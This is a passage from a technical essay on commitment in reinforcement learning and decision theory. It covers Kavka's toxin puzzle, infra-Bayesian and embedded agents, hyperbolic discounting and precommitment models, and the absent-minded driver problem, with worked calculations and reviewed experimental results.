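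*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* develops this remedy for environments that have many states and change with the agent's policy. Its algorithm compares the total rewards of pairs of slightly different policies to estimate which changes would increase reward, then adjusts the policy accordingly, while keeping the probability of every action above a small minimum. The paper proves that the algorithm gets close to the best policy, not just a stable one, in a polynomial number of steps.

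The guarantee has two conditions. First, the bonus the algorithm adds for randomising must be strong compared with how sharply the environment responds to the policy. Second, the agent must visit every state reasonably often whatever its policy. The toxin process violates the second condition, because an agent that always refuses never reaches the paid state.

The bonus also reduces the reward the agent earns. If the bonus is 5 times the entropy of the agent's choice, a standard measure of randomness, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus in the toxin process drinks about 90 per cent of the time. Excluding the bonus, it earns about 8.2 a day instead of 9.

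When the payer simulates the agent, the engineer can recover the missing term without changing any parameters. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Newcomb-like problems as ones in which the world contains several things that are approximately the agent. The copy in the payer's simulated afternoon is one of them, so the engineer can count its choice as one of the agent's own.

1. The copy chooses first. If it drinks, the real agent receives 10 and then loses $d$ on average. If it refuses, the day is worth 0. Its choice therefore contributes $10 - d$ to the estimated slope.
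2. The real agent chooses in the afternoon, which contributes $-d$, as before.
3. The sum is $10 - 2d$, the true slope.

REINFORCE then trains the agent to drink. The experiment with Kimi K2.6 could have used the same correction, since the trainers ran all the copies. If they had counted each answer's effect on the other copies, the slope would have changed from −1 to +1, and training would have favoured cooperating.

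This method requires the payer's records and a way to decide which computations count as the agent. It wouldn't work for a driver who judges a hitchhiker by his face, because the driver's impression is not a sample from the hitchhiker's policy and so can't be reinforced. The agent must also behave the same way in the simulation as in reality. A policy that could tell them apart would earn the most by drinking in the simulation and refusing to drink in reality.

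### Planning for the worst case

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that evaluates whole policies by their worst case. They used *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor introduced in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about its environment, and the usual guarantees that it will learn to act well assume one hypothesis is true. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) explains that this assumption rarely holds when agents model each other, because Alice would enter an infinite loop if she simulated Bob while he was simulating her.

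An infra-Bayesian agent averages over possibilities only when it has reasonable probabilities for them. For the rest it assumes the worst. Its basic unit is an *affine measure*, a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$. Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over complete histories, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is a fixed amount of value. If $f$ gives the total reward of each history, the pair assigns the value

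$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

The agent has a set of these pairs for each policy, and the sets can differ. A policy's value is the lowest value that any pair in its set assigns to it, and the agent picks the policy with the highest value.

The rule for learning from observations is what bears most directly on commitment. Let $L$ equal 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others. The update is

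$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)f)\big).$$

The agent keeps the histories that fit at their original weights and moves the expected reward of the ruled-out histories into $b$. A Bayesian agent would drop the ruled-out histories and scale up the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1.

A variant of the toxin process shows the difference. Suppose the payer pays 2 on every morning when it does not pay 10. Before the agent sees the money, always drinking is worth 9 and always refusing is worth 2. Once the agent has seen the money, the update gives the following values.

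| Policy | Weight left on being paid | Day's reward if paid | Offset $b$ | Value after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drink | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Drink half the time | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 5.75 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The last column equals each policy's value in advance, so the agent still prefers to drink. A Bayesian agent would compare the rewards in the third column and refuse to drink. The infra-Bayesian update ends with a rescaling step, which doesn't change the ranking of policies as long as the agent rescales them all by the same amount.

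Aryal and colleagues did not test a case like this, because their program handles only *stateless* problems, in which the agent faces the same single choice each round. They tested policy dependence with Newcomb's problem, putting a reward of 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor was given the probability $p$ that the agent's policy would take only the opaque box, and it predicted one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is its accuracy. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 therefore adds $10(2\alpha - 1)$ to the expected contents of the opaque box but gives up the 1 in the transparent box. These amounts are equal at $\alpha = 0.55$.

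In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, which is the best policy in each case. With a perfect predictor it earned 10, compared with 1 for always taking both boxes. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach was optimal in Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

This shows good planning more than good learning. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that there was "nothing to be learned". The worst case was therefore also the expected case. The agent took one box because it evaluated whole policies, and any other planner that did so with the same information would have done the same.

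Worst-case reasoning matters once the agent is unsure about its environment, but it can be too pessimistic. In another experiment, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the second arm also had some chance of giving a penalty of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, where regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world. A Bayesian agent that wrongly thought only 1 per cent of worlds were risky had a median regret of 609.6. But when only 1 per cent were risky and the Bayesian agent knew it, its median regret was 0.4, while the infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6.

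Pessimism can also weaken a commitment in the toxin process. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the payer decides each morning by reading its policy or by tossing a coin. An agent that drinks with probability $d$ earns $10d - d^2$ from the reader and $5 - 0.5d$ from the coin-tosser. The lower of these two values is highest at $d = 0.5$, where both equal 4.75, so an infra-Bayesian agent would drink only half the time. A Bayesian agent that gave the reader a probability of more than 1/17 would maximise its expected reward by always drinking, and would earn 9 if the payer did read its policy.

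### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes *embedded Bayesian agents*, which predict their own actions as well as their observations, as parts of a single universe. A conventional planner instead predicts how the environment will respond to each action and treats its own choice as coming from outside that environment. An embedded agent can therefore treat its own action as evidence about other things in the universe, such as what similar agents will do.

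This leads the agent to reason as evidential decision theory recommends, and so to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that it is reasonable to expect such similarities. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will consider it more likely from the start.

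Meulemans and colleagues proved that these agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium* when they interact. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is close to the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with that of others. The proof requires each agent to give some probability to the true universe from the beginning. This is hard to arrange because adding one agent's actual policy to another's hypotheses can change the second agent's best policy, and the first agent's hypotheses may not include that new policy. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a predictor without this problem exists, but it belongs to an idealised agent that starts with every computable universe among its hypotheses. Their work builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run exactly.

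Even the ideal agent would refuse the toxin if it chose afresh in the afternoon, as would any evidential reasoner who had already seen the money. Meulemans and colleagues support evidential decision theory by citing Arif Ahmed's thought experiments, in which causal reasoners make inconsistent choices over time and evidential reasoners don't. But in the toxin process evidential reasoners are inconsistent too, since in the morning they would prefer to be agents who drink, and in the afternoon they would refuse.

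If the payment stayed hidden until the evening, self-prediction could make the agent drink, but perhaps not for long. Suppose the agent believes that it drinks with some fixed probability and at first considers every value equally likely. On the first day, as in the copy game under the same assumption, its expected chance of payment is 2/3 if it drinks and 1/3 if it refuses. The difference is worth 3.33 and drinking costs 1, so the agent drinks. Each day adds two observations about its drinking probability, its own act and the payer's decision, so its next act changes its estimate less. After $n$ days the difference is worth $10/(2n+3)$. On the fifth day, when $n=4$, that is 0.91, and the agent refuses. An agent that reasons this way doesn't drink with a fixed probability, so its model of itself was wrong, and the convergence proof doesn't apply to an agent whose hypotheses leave out the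 truth.

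## Can an agent whose preferences shift over time learn to bind itself?

In the toxin process, commitment is valuable because somebody else responds to the agent's policy. An agent can also need commitment when nobody is watching it, if its preferences are *time-inconsistent*. This means that a plan that is best by its preferences today is no longer best by its preferences later, even though it has learned nothing new, so the agent needs to bind its later self to the plan.

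### How a preference reverses

The standard example is hyperbolic discounting, under which an agent values a reward $r$ that is $D$ steps away at

$$\frac{r}{1+kD},$$

where $k$ measures the agent's impatience. Behavioural studies generally find that this formula fits the choices of people and animals better than exponential discounting does. Suppose an agent with $k = 1$ can have either a reward of 5 at time 10 or a reward of 10 at time 13.

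| Time of judgement | Value of 5 at time 10 | Value of 10 at time 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

At time 0 the agent prefers the larger reward. It values the two equally at time 8, and at time 10 it values the smaller one twice as much as the larger. If the agent can remove the smaller reward from its options, it will want to do so only before time 8. An agent that had bound itself this way would regret it by time 10 and would then give up as much as 2.5 to get the option back, so the binding has to be hard to undo.

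The preference reverses because hyperbolic discounting penalises the same wait less when it is further off. With $k = 1$, postponing an immediate reward by one step halves its value, while postponing a reward from nine steps away to ten reduces it by only one eleventh (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026, *Decoupling Time and Risk*).

This cannot happen under exponential discounting, because the larger reward is always worth $2\gamma^3$ times as much as the smaller one. An agent therefore prefers the larger reward throughout if $\gamma$ is above about 0.79, and the smaller one throughout if $\gamma$ is lower.

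How early a hyperbolic agent must bind itself depends on its impatience, $k$. The agent values the two rewards equally at time $7 + 1/k$, so an agent with $k = 10$ must bind itself before time 7.1. An agent with $k$ below 1/3 doesn't need to bind itself, because the smaller reward has passed before the agent would start to prefer it.

Engineers can also produce preference reversals unintentionally. An agent that adds up the rewards of the next ten steps and ignores everything beyond them is time-inconsistent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* lists this "bounded planning" among the alternatives to exponential discounting. At time 0, such an agent counts the reward of 5 but not the reward of 10. From time 3, it counts both and prefers the larger. If it had been offered a binding option at time 0, it might have committed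 itself to the smaller reward. Binding serves the preferences an agent has when it binds itself, even when its later preferences are better.

### Three ways to plan

Theorists distinguish three kinds of planner with shifting preferences.

A *naive* planner makes the plan that looks best now and assumes it will carry it out. In the example, it plans at time 0 to wait for the 10, but takes the 5 at time 10. It would not give up reward for a binding option, because it doesn't expect to need one.

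A *sophisticated* planner predicts what its later selves will do and chooses the best plan they will follow. Without a binding option, it also takes the 5, as it predicted. With a binding option at time 0, it secures the 10. The option is worth 0.26 to it at that point, the difference between 0.71 and 0.45. That value rises slightly to 0.29 at time 4, then falls to zero at time 8.

A *resolute* planner adopts the plan that is best at the start and follows it even when its current preferences favour something else. It waits for the 10 without being bound. Of the three planners, only this one keeps a commitment in the sense of Kavka's puzzle, since at time 10 it could take the smaller reward and its preferences at that moment favour doing so.

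The paper on inverse reinforcement learning has an example that separates all three by their results. An agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise, for −16, or go home. If it exercises, it enjoys the benefits one step later, for 30. It discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$. Judged from the start, buying, exercising and enjoying are together worth

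$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which is better than going home. But once the agent has the membership, exercising is immediate and is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better.

| Planner | Choice between 5 and 10, unbound | A free binding option at time 0 | What it does about the gym | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to wait, then takes 5 | Sees no need for it | Buys a membership and doesn't go | −1 |
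| Sophisticated | Takes 5, as expected | Binds itself and gets 10 | Never joins | 0 |
| Resolute | Waits for 10 | Doesn't need it | Joins and exercises | 1 |

A sophisticated agent could reach the value of 1 by signing a contract that fined it more than 1 for skipping the exercise. Going home would then be worse than exercising, so the agent would exercise and never pay the fine. People use many such arrangements. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) mentions websites that transfer a user's money to a charity if the user misses a goal, and gambling machines in Australia, Canada and Norway that make each player set a spending limit in advance and switch off when the player reaches it.

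In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) studied a simpler form of impatience, in which an agent must complete a task in several steps and weighs immediate costs $b$ times as heavily as later ones. They proved that a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most $b$ times the lowest possible, because the agent exaggerates the cost of the present step but correctly predicts everything after it. No commitment device can therefore reduce its costs by more than a factor of $b$.

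A naive agent has no such protection. Suppose a chore costs 1 today, the cost rises by 40 per cent a day, the deadline is in eleven days, and $b = 2$. Each day, doing the chore immediately feels like twice its current cost and doing it the next day feels like 1.4 times, so a naive agent puts it off until the deadline, when it costs about 40. A sophisticated agent knows that if it waits today, it will do the chore in two days, at a cost of 1.96. That feels slightly better than doing it today, which feels like 2, so it waits, and its cost is close to the maximum the theorem allows. If it could bind itself today to do the chore tomorrow, the cost would be 1.4.

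### How a learner comes to bind itself

Simple learners cannot predict their own later choices, as the sophisticated planner does, but they can still learn to bind themselves. The first difficulty is getting them to discount hyperbolically.

Most value-based learners, including Q-learning and SARSA, use *temporal-difference learning*. At each step, the learner moves the value of the state it just left towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the new state. Because it discounts over only one step at a time, applying the hyperbolic formula at each step doesn't produce hyperbolic discounting over longer delays. With $k = 1$, a one-step wait halves the value. A ten-step wait halves it ten times, leaving less than a thousandth of the reward, whereas the hyperbolic formula would leave one eleventh. The learner is therefore discounting exponentially with $\gamma = 0.5$, and its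 preferences never reverse.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, solved this by building one agent from many small learners. Each learner discounts exponentially with its own $\gamma$ and keeps its own table of values. The agent chooses its actions by combining the values that all the learners assign to them. If the learners' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average value for a reward of 1 at delay $D$ is

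$$\int_0^1 \gamma^D \, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+D},$$

which is hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$. In simulations, 200 learners matched the hyperbola almost perfectly. The separate tables are essential. When the learners shared a single table, the agent went back to discounting exponentially over a chain of states.

None of the small learners changes its preference. In the choice between 5 and 10, the 79 per cent of learners with $\gamma$ below 0.79 always favour the smaller reward, and the other 21 per cent always favour the larger. Only each group's contribution to the total changes. At time 0 both rewards are so far away that the impatient learners value them at almost nothing, so the patient minority determines which reward has the higher total value. By time 10 the smaller reward is immediate, and the impatient majority outweighs the patient minority.

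In *A Reinforcement Learning Model of Precommitment in Decision Making*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) used this agent to model precommitment. The agent first chooses between two states. In one, it can later choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. The other leads only to the larger reward, so the agent binds itself by going there. It learned to do this when there was enough time between the first choice and the later one.

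Putting the early choice at time 0 and the late choice at time 10 shows how the learning works.

1. At the late choice the agent usually takes the 5, since the combined values favour it.
2. Every learner observes this and updates its values accordingly. The combined value at time 0 of keeping the choice open therefore settles near 0.45, the value of receiving 5 at time 10.
3. The combined value at time 0 of the state that leads only to the 10 settles near 0.71.
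4. The agent goes to the state with the higher value, and so binds itself.

The agent learns from experience of its later choices to do what a sophisticated planner would do, without predicting anything about itself. A Q-learner with a binding action learns to use it in the toxin process in the same way. Kurth-Nelson and Redish likewise say that precommitment in people and animals could arise from reinforcement alone, without conscious anticipation of a change in preference.

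This depends on the learners updating their values from what the whole agent actually does, as they do in the 2009 model. Suppose each learner instead updated its values as if the agent would later take the action that learner rates highest, as an independent Q-learner would. The patient learners would then value the open choice as if it led to the 10, and the impatient ones as if it led to the 5. On average the open choice would be worth 0.722 and the bound state 0.714, so the agent would take the open choice and then the 5. Such an agent would be naive, and more training would not correct this.

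The 2012 paper uses the model to predict that agents should bind themselves more readily when the larger reward is much larger and comes much later than the smaller one. If the larger reward is only slightly better, agents may never prefer it, even well in advance. The most impulsive agents should show the strongest preference for binding, provided that the binding option comes long enough before the temptation. For patient agents, the timing should hardly matter.

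The model is also very sensitive to the exact shape of the discounting curve. Kurth-Nelson and Redish took two people whose choices were best fitted by nearly the same hyperbola, with $k$ close to 1 per day, and calculated whether each should want to bind themselves before a choice, six days away, between 100 dollars immediately and 150 dollars a day later. An exact hyperbola with $k = 1$ would favour binding, by about 19 to 14. But because the two people's actual curves departed slightly from that hyperbola, the model predicted that one should want to bind themselves and the other should not. These predictions were calculated from measured curves, and nobody offered the two people a binding option.

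### A rival model that did not precommit

Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared four models of hyperbolic learning in 2010, and only theirs learned to precommit. The other three discounted hyperbolically only in special cases, such as a single transition between states or an environment with no choices.

One of the three was the *hyperbolically discounted temporal-difference* model of William Alexander and Joshua Brown. It manages with one learner and one table of values by making the discount at each step depend on how far a reward's value has already shrunk. If $V$ is the value one step later and no reward arrives in between, the value now is

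$$\frac{V}{1 + kV/\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the reward the agent expects from the whole trial. With $k = 1$ and a reward of 10, the values at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are 10, 5, 3.33 and 2.5, exactly as the hyperbolic formula requires. The model needs no clock because the shrunken value shows how long the wait is.

The model has trouble with precommitment because the rule never reverses the order of two values with the same $\bar r$. Suppose $\bar r$ is 10 throughout the trial. At time 10, the smaller reward is worth 5 and the larger 2.5. Ten steps earlier, at time 0, the rule reduces these values to 0.83 and 0.71, so the smaller reward is still worth more. An agent that prefers the smaller reward at time 10 therefore also prefers it at time 0 and has no reason to bind itself.

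Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, replied that the model precommits with a minor adjustment, which is to define $\bar r$ as the reward still available from the current point on instead of the total for the trial. In the example, $\bar r$ is then 5 on the path to the smaller reward and 10 on the path to the larger one. The values at time 0 become 0.45 and 0.71, so the agent binds itself. This arithmetic makes the reply plausible, but the simulations it cites are unpublished.

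Zarr and colleagues also tested the two models by asking 25 people to make hypothetical choices between money now and a series of three 1,000-dollar payments starting months or years later. In the model with many learners, each payment loses value independently of the others. In Alexander and Brown's model, payments close to one another raise each other's value. The model with many learners generally fitted the choices better, even though two of the researchers had created the other one. However, the answers were noisy, and the experiment did not involve precommitment.

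### Do people bind themselves for this reason?

Studer, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, gave 59 heterosexual men the option to bind themselves. The rewards were pictures of women. In one task, the men could have a less attractive picture at once or wait 4, 7 or 10 seconds for a more attractive one, and they could give up waiting at any moment. In the other, the more attractive picture required 2, 4 or 6 hard squeezes of a handgrip. On half the trials, the men could first remove the easy option.

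The men removed it in about half of these trials, 49 per cent in the waiting task and 52 per cent in the squeezing task. They obtained the better picture slightly more often when the binding option was available, in 77 per cent of trials compared with 71 per cent in the waiting task, and in 83 per cent compared with 79 per cent in the squeezing task.

Studer and colleagues concluded that the men bound themselves to remove a distraction that reduced their motivation, rather than to guard against a failure of willpower. When the men chose the better picture without binding themselves, they abandoned it in only 1.7 per cent of ordinary trials in the waiting task and 0.5 per cent in the squeezing task. If they had been protecting themselves against a change of preference, such changes should have been common. They also bound themselves most often when they already strongly preferred the better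 picture, not when the easy one was most tempting.

Studer and colleagues note that this agrees with one of Kurth-Nelson and Redish's predictions, that binding becomes more common as the larger reward's advantage grows. But the result is weak evidence for the learning model as a whole. The men decided whether to bind themselves immediately before the choice, whereas in the model binding becomes attractive only when the temptation is further away. The trials also lasted only seconds, and people may treat decisions about a pension or an addiction differently.

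### Holding to the plan without a binding option

Binding requires someone to set up a constraint in advance. Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe another remedy, *bundling*, which requires no preparation. A person who bundles treats a single choice as a choice about a whole category, for example by asking whether to smoke at all instead of whether to smoke this cigarette.

Suppose that the choice between 5 now and 10 three steps later comes back every five steps. On the first occasion alone, taking the 5 is better by 2.5. On every later occasion, judged from now, waiting for the 10 is slightly better. If the agent treats its present choice as settling this occasion and the next 27, always waiting is slightly better overall. This resembles rating policies instead of actions and has the same weakness, because taking the 5 this once and waiting on all later occasions would be better still. Bundling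 choices this way therefore works only for an agent that doesn't consider making an exception.

In 2019, Fedus and colleagues brought hyperbolic discounting to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values. They trained a network to estimate action values for several discount factors at once, then combined the estimates into an approximately hyperbolic value. The agent took the action with the highest combined value. Like the 2009 model, theirs uses many exponentially discounted estimates, but a large network produces them and the agent plays video games.

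Moghimi and colleagues object that this agent restarts its discounting at every step, so its behaviour need not be optimal by any single standard. They illustrate this with a choice between 1 dollar today and 1.10 dollars tomorrow. With $k = 1$ per day, an agent offered this choice today prefers the 1 dollar, but if the offer is a year away, it prefers the 1.10. To act on that plan when the year is up, it must take the 1.10 even though it would take the 1 dollar if the same offer came today. An agent whose policy depends only on the current state cannot do this.

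Researchers have responded to the inconsistency in two ways. One is to look for a plan that the agent will not want to abandon. Bayraktar and colleagues (2024) treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, in which no self would gain by changing its own action, given what the later selves will do. Lesmana and Pun (2021) developed reinforcement learning methods on the same principle. The equilibrium is to take the 5 in the choice between 5 and 10, and never to join in the gym example. This is sophisticated planning, and it resembles a strongly ratifiable policy because every action is the best one available given the rest of the policy. The agent becomes consistent by giving up the plan it could not keep, and by its preferences at time 0 it loses 0.26.

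The other response is to keep the original plan and make the agent follow it. Moghimi and colleagues do this by including the time in what the agent observes and always discounting from the start of the episode. If $d_t$ is the weight that the agent gives at time 0 to a reward at time $t$, the action values satisfy

$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{d_{t+1}}{d_t}\,\max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a').$$

This differs from the ordinary Q-learning equation only in that the discount per step changes during the episode. With $k = 1$, the first step multiplies value by 1/2 and the eleventh by 11/12. At time 10, waiting three steps for the larger reward multiplies its value by 11/14, to 7.86. The smaller reward is worth 5, so the agent waits.

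The version for neural networks achieves this by multiplying the weight of each estimate by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the estimate's discount factor, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. If the discount factors are evenly spread, the patient estimates, those with the highest 21 per cent of discount factors, have 21 per cent of the weight at time 0 and 92 per cent by time 10. The impatient estimates therefore no longer determine the choice when the smaller reward arrives.

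This agent behaves like a resolute planner, and Moghimi and colleagues describe their method as finding the best plan "under the assumption of pre-commitment". Whether it keeps a locally irrational commitment depends on which preferences we judge it by. A hyperbolic agent that judged afresh at time 10 would value the smaller reward at 5 and the larger at 2.5, so waiting would mean giving up the option it valued more. The time-consistent agent never makes that judgement, because its designers applied the preferences of time 0 throughout. By its own action values, waiting is the better option.

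The agent also keeps its commitment only as long as its clock isn't reset. If an engineer restarted the agent at time 10, it would count that moment as time 0, value the smaller reward at 5 and the larger at 2.5, and take the smaller one.

Holding preferences fixed would not help in the toxin process, where the agent refuses to drink even though its preferences never shift.

### Results in Atari games

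Moghimi and colleagues trained their agent on 50 Atari games with $k = 0.05$ and ten discount factors, and compared it with four other agents.

| Compared with | Games in which the time-consistent agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The hyperbolic agent of Fedus and colleagues | 39 | 18.1% |
| The same agent with the time added to its input | 33 | 8.0% |
| An agent with ten discount factors that acts only on the largest | 36 | 17.0% |
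| An ordinary exponential agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ | 40 | 51.3% |

The second row is the most informative because both agents receive the same information, including the time. Giving the 2019 agent the time reduced the median improvement over it from 18.1 to 8.0 per cent, so part of the original advantage came from knowing the time. The remaining difference is due to how the two agents discount. The two exponential agents did not receive the time, so their results combine the effects of knowing the time and of discounting.

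The experiment was fairly small. Moghimi and colleagues trained each agent three times per game, for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and left out several especially difficult games. They measured performance with clipped rewards, which treat large and small gains more alike. They do not claim that their agent is among the best at Atari.

The results are only indirect evidence about commitment. Nobody designed these games to tempt a player away from a plan, so a better score doesn't show that the agent resisted temptation. The improvement may partly come from the growing weight of the more patient estimates, which makes the agent look further ahead as a game goes on. However, the agent that always acts on its largest discount factor is patient from the start and usually did worse, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

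A second experiment comes closer to a choice between a smaller and a larger reward. The agent manages savings for 30 periods, starting with 100. Halfway through it can spend 100 on one goal, and at the end it can spend 150 on another that is worth twice as much. With hyperbolic discounting at $k = 0.05$, the agent took the early goal in 44 per cent of runs and the late one in 59 per cent. With exponential discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, it took the early goal in 28 per cent and the late one in 70 per cent.

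Moghimi and colleagues interpret this as a preference reversal, but simple impatience would have much the same effect. Delaying a reward from period 15 to period 30 reduces its value by 30 per cent for their hyperbolic agent and by only 14 per cent for their exponential agent. An exponential agent with $\gamma$ of about 0.977 would weigh the two goals just as the hyperbolic agent does. An experiment could show a reversal only if the same agent chose between the same two rewards at different times.

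### Risk as a second source of inconsistency

An agent can be inconsistent without any discounting if its objective includes risk as well as average reward. Suppose an agent scores a plan by its mean reward minus a tenth of the variance. It tosses a coin, getting nothing on heads and a choice between 10 and 20 on tails. Before the toss, planning to take 10 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, for a score of 2.5. Planning to take 20 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, for a score of 0, so the agent plans to take 10. Once the coin has landed on tails, there is no variance left, and the agent prefers 20. Tail-risk criteria, which score a plan only by the average of its worst outcomes, cause similar trouble. If a tenth of all episodes are certain to end with nothing, an agent that optimizes only the worst tenth is indifferent at the start to what it does in the others. Once it is in one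 of the others, it starts optimizing the worst tenth of the outcomes still possible. Moghimi and colleagues handle such criteria by having the agent keep a running total of its past rewards, which lets it keep judging each choice by its effect on the whole episode as seen from the start, so their agent would still take 10 after tails.

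## What if the agent cannot tell its situations apart?

An agent that cannot tell two situations apart has to choose one rule for both. The rule that is best in advance can look wrong once the agent is in one of them, even if its preferences never change and nobody reads its policy. Game theorists call it *imperfect recall* when an agent forgets something it used to know. In the extreme case, *absentmindedness*, an agent passes through the same situation twice and cannot tell the second time that it has been there before.

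### The driver who loses count

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) illustrates absentmindedness with a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

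A plan without chance never gets him home, because he either always exits, for 0, or always continues, for 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each junction, his expected payoff is

$$U(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

His expected payoff is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 4/3. He has to randomise afresh at each junction. If he tossed a coin once, in the bar, to decide between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff would be at most 1, because those plans yield 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a 1957 result that randomising at each decision beats every deterministic plan only when the agent is absentminded.

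Suppose he adopts the two-thirds rule and comes to a junction. On nine average trips he would reach the first junction nine times and the second six times, so he believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first. He then reconsiders his rule, imagining that a new $p$ would apply both here and at any junction still to come. Its expected payoff is

$$\tfrac35\,(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac25\,(4 - 3p),$$

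which is highest at $p = 1/3$. By this calculation the new rule is worth 1.8 and the old one 1.6, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would come to a junction.

He would be unwise to make a habit of this, because a driver who continues one time in three from the start earns only 1 on average. The calculation is wrong because it takes the 2/5 chance of being at the second junction from the old rule, and a driver using the new rule would get that far less often. If he corrected his belief to fit the new rule and reconsidered, he would prefer $p = 1/2$, then 5/12, and with further rounds he would approach 4/9. At 4/9 he would no longer want to change, but he would earn only 1.19 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise found that an agent may want to abandon the best plan and may be willing to keep a worse one.

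### Changing one choice at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but are consistent with each other. At a junction the driver controls only his choice there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed. He expects that behaviour to follow the two-thirds rule.

| | If this is the first junction (probability 3/5) | If this is the second (probability 2/5) | Average |
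|---|---|---|---|
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing past the first junction is worth 2 because he will then exit at the second a third of the time, for 4, and otherwise reach the motel, for 1. Exiting and continuing have the same average payoff, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that the best plan is consistent if one treats the driver as a series of selves who each control one choice, but disagreed about whether he should reason this way.

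The driver expects 4/3 in the bar but 1.6 at every junction. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) observe in *The Forgetful Passenger* that absentmindedness can change probabilities without any new information. Trips that pass the first exit contain two junctions, so an average over junctions counts them twice, and it is higher because only these trips have a positive payoff.

The reply generalises. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the expected payoff from a single deviation, weighted by how often the agent reaches the situation, equals a partial derivative of the plan's value in advance. So if no small change can improve a plan, the agent has no reason to make a single deviation from it. In the driver's case, the slope of $U$ is $4 - 6p$, which equals the value of continuing minus the value of exiting, multiplied by the average number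 of junctions per trip.

But a plan can pass this test without being the best. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an absentminded agent chooses left with probability $a$ at a place it may visit twice, and then with probability $b$ at a final place. Its expected payoff is

$$a^2 b + 3a(1-a)(1-b).$$

The best plan is to always go left, which earns 1. An agent with $a = 1/2$ and $b = 0$ earns only 0.75, but it cannot do better by changing any one choice. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Tewolde and colleagues therefore looked for plans that cannot be improved by changing any one choice. Across 61 problems, a family of algorithms called *regret matching*, which favours actions according to how much better they would have done so far, found such plans much faster than gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude.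 The algorithms were given each problem's structure, so the experiments test planning, not learning by trial and error.

### What a learner does on this road

A learner that averages all the reward following each action gets the same numbers as Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply. In nine typical trips under the two-thirds rule, the driver exits five times, three times for 0 and twice for 4, an average of 1.6. He continues ten times, and the rewards that eventually follow also average 1.6. Each average measures the result of one action while the rest of the driver's behaviour stays the same, so the learner never evaluates a change of rule at both junctions. Because the two averages are equal, the two-thirds rule is ratifiable as well as best.

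Q-learning updates its estimates during the trip. When the driver continues past the first junction, the agent updates its estimate for continuing using the stored value of the next state, which it can't tell apart from the first. But the second junction is worth 2 under the two-thirds rule, while the stored value is at most an average over both junctions. If the agent followed that rule for long enough, its estimates would settle at 1.6 for exiting and 1.36 for continuing, so it would start to exit more often. The two estimates are equal only when it continues a third of the time, which earns it an average of 1. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver was tempted by the same rule, but because of a different error.

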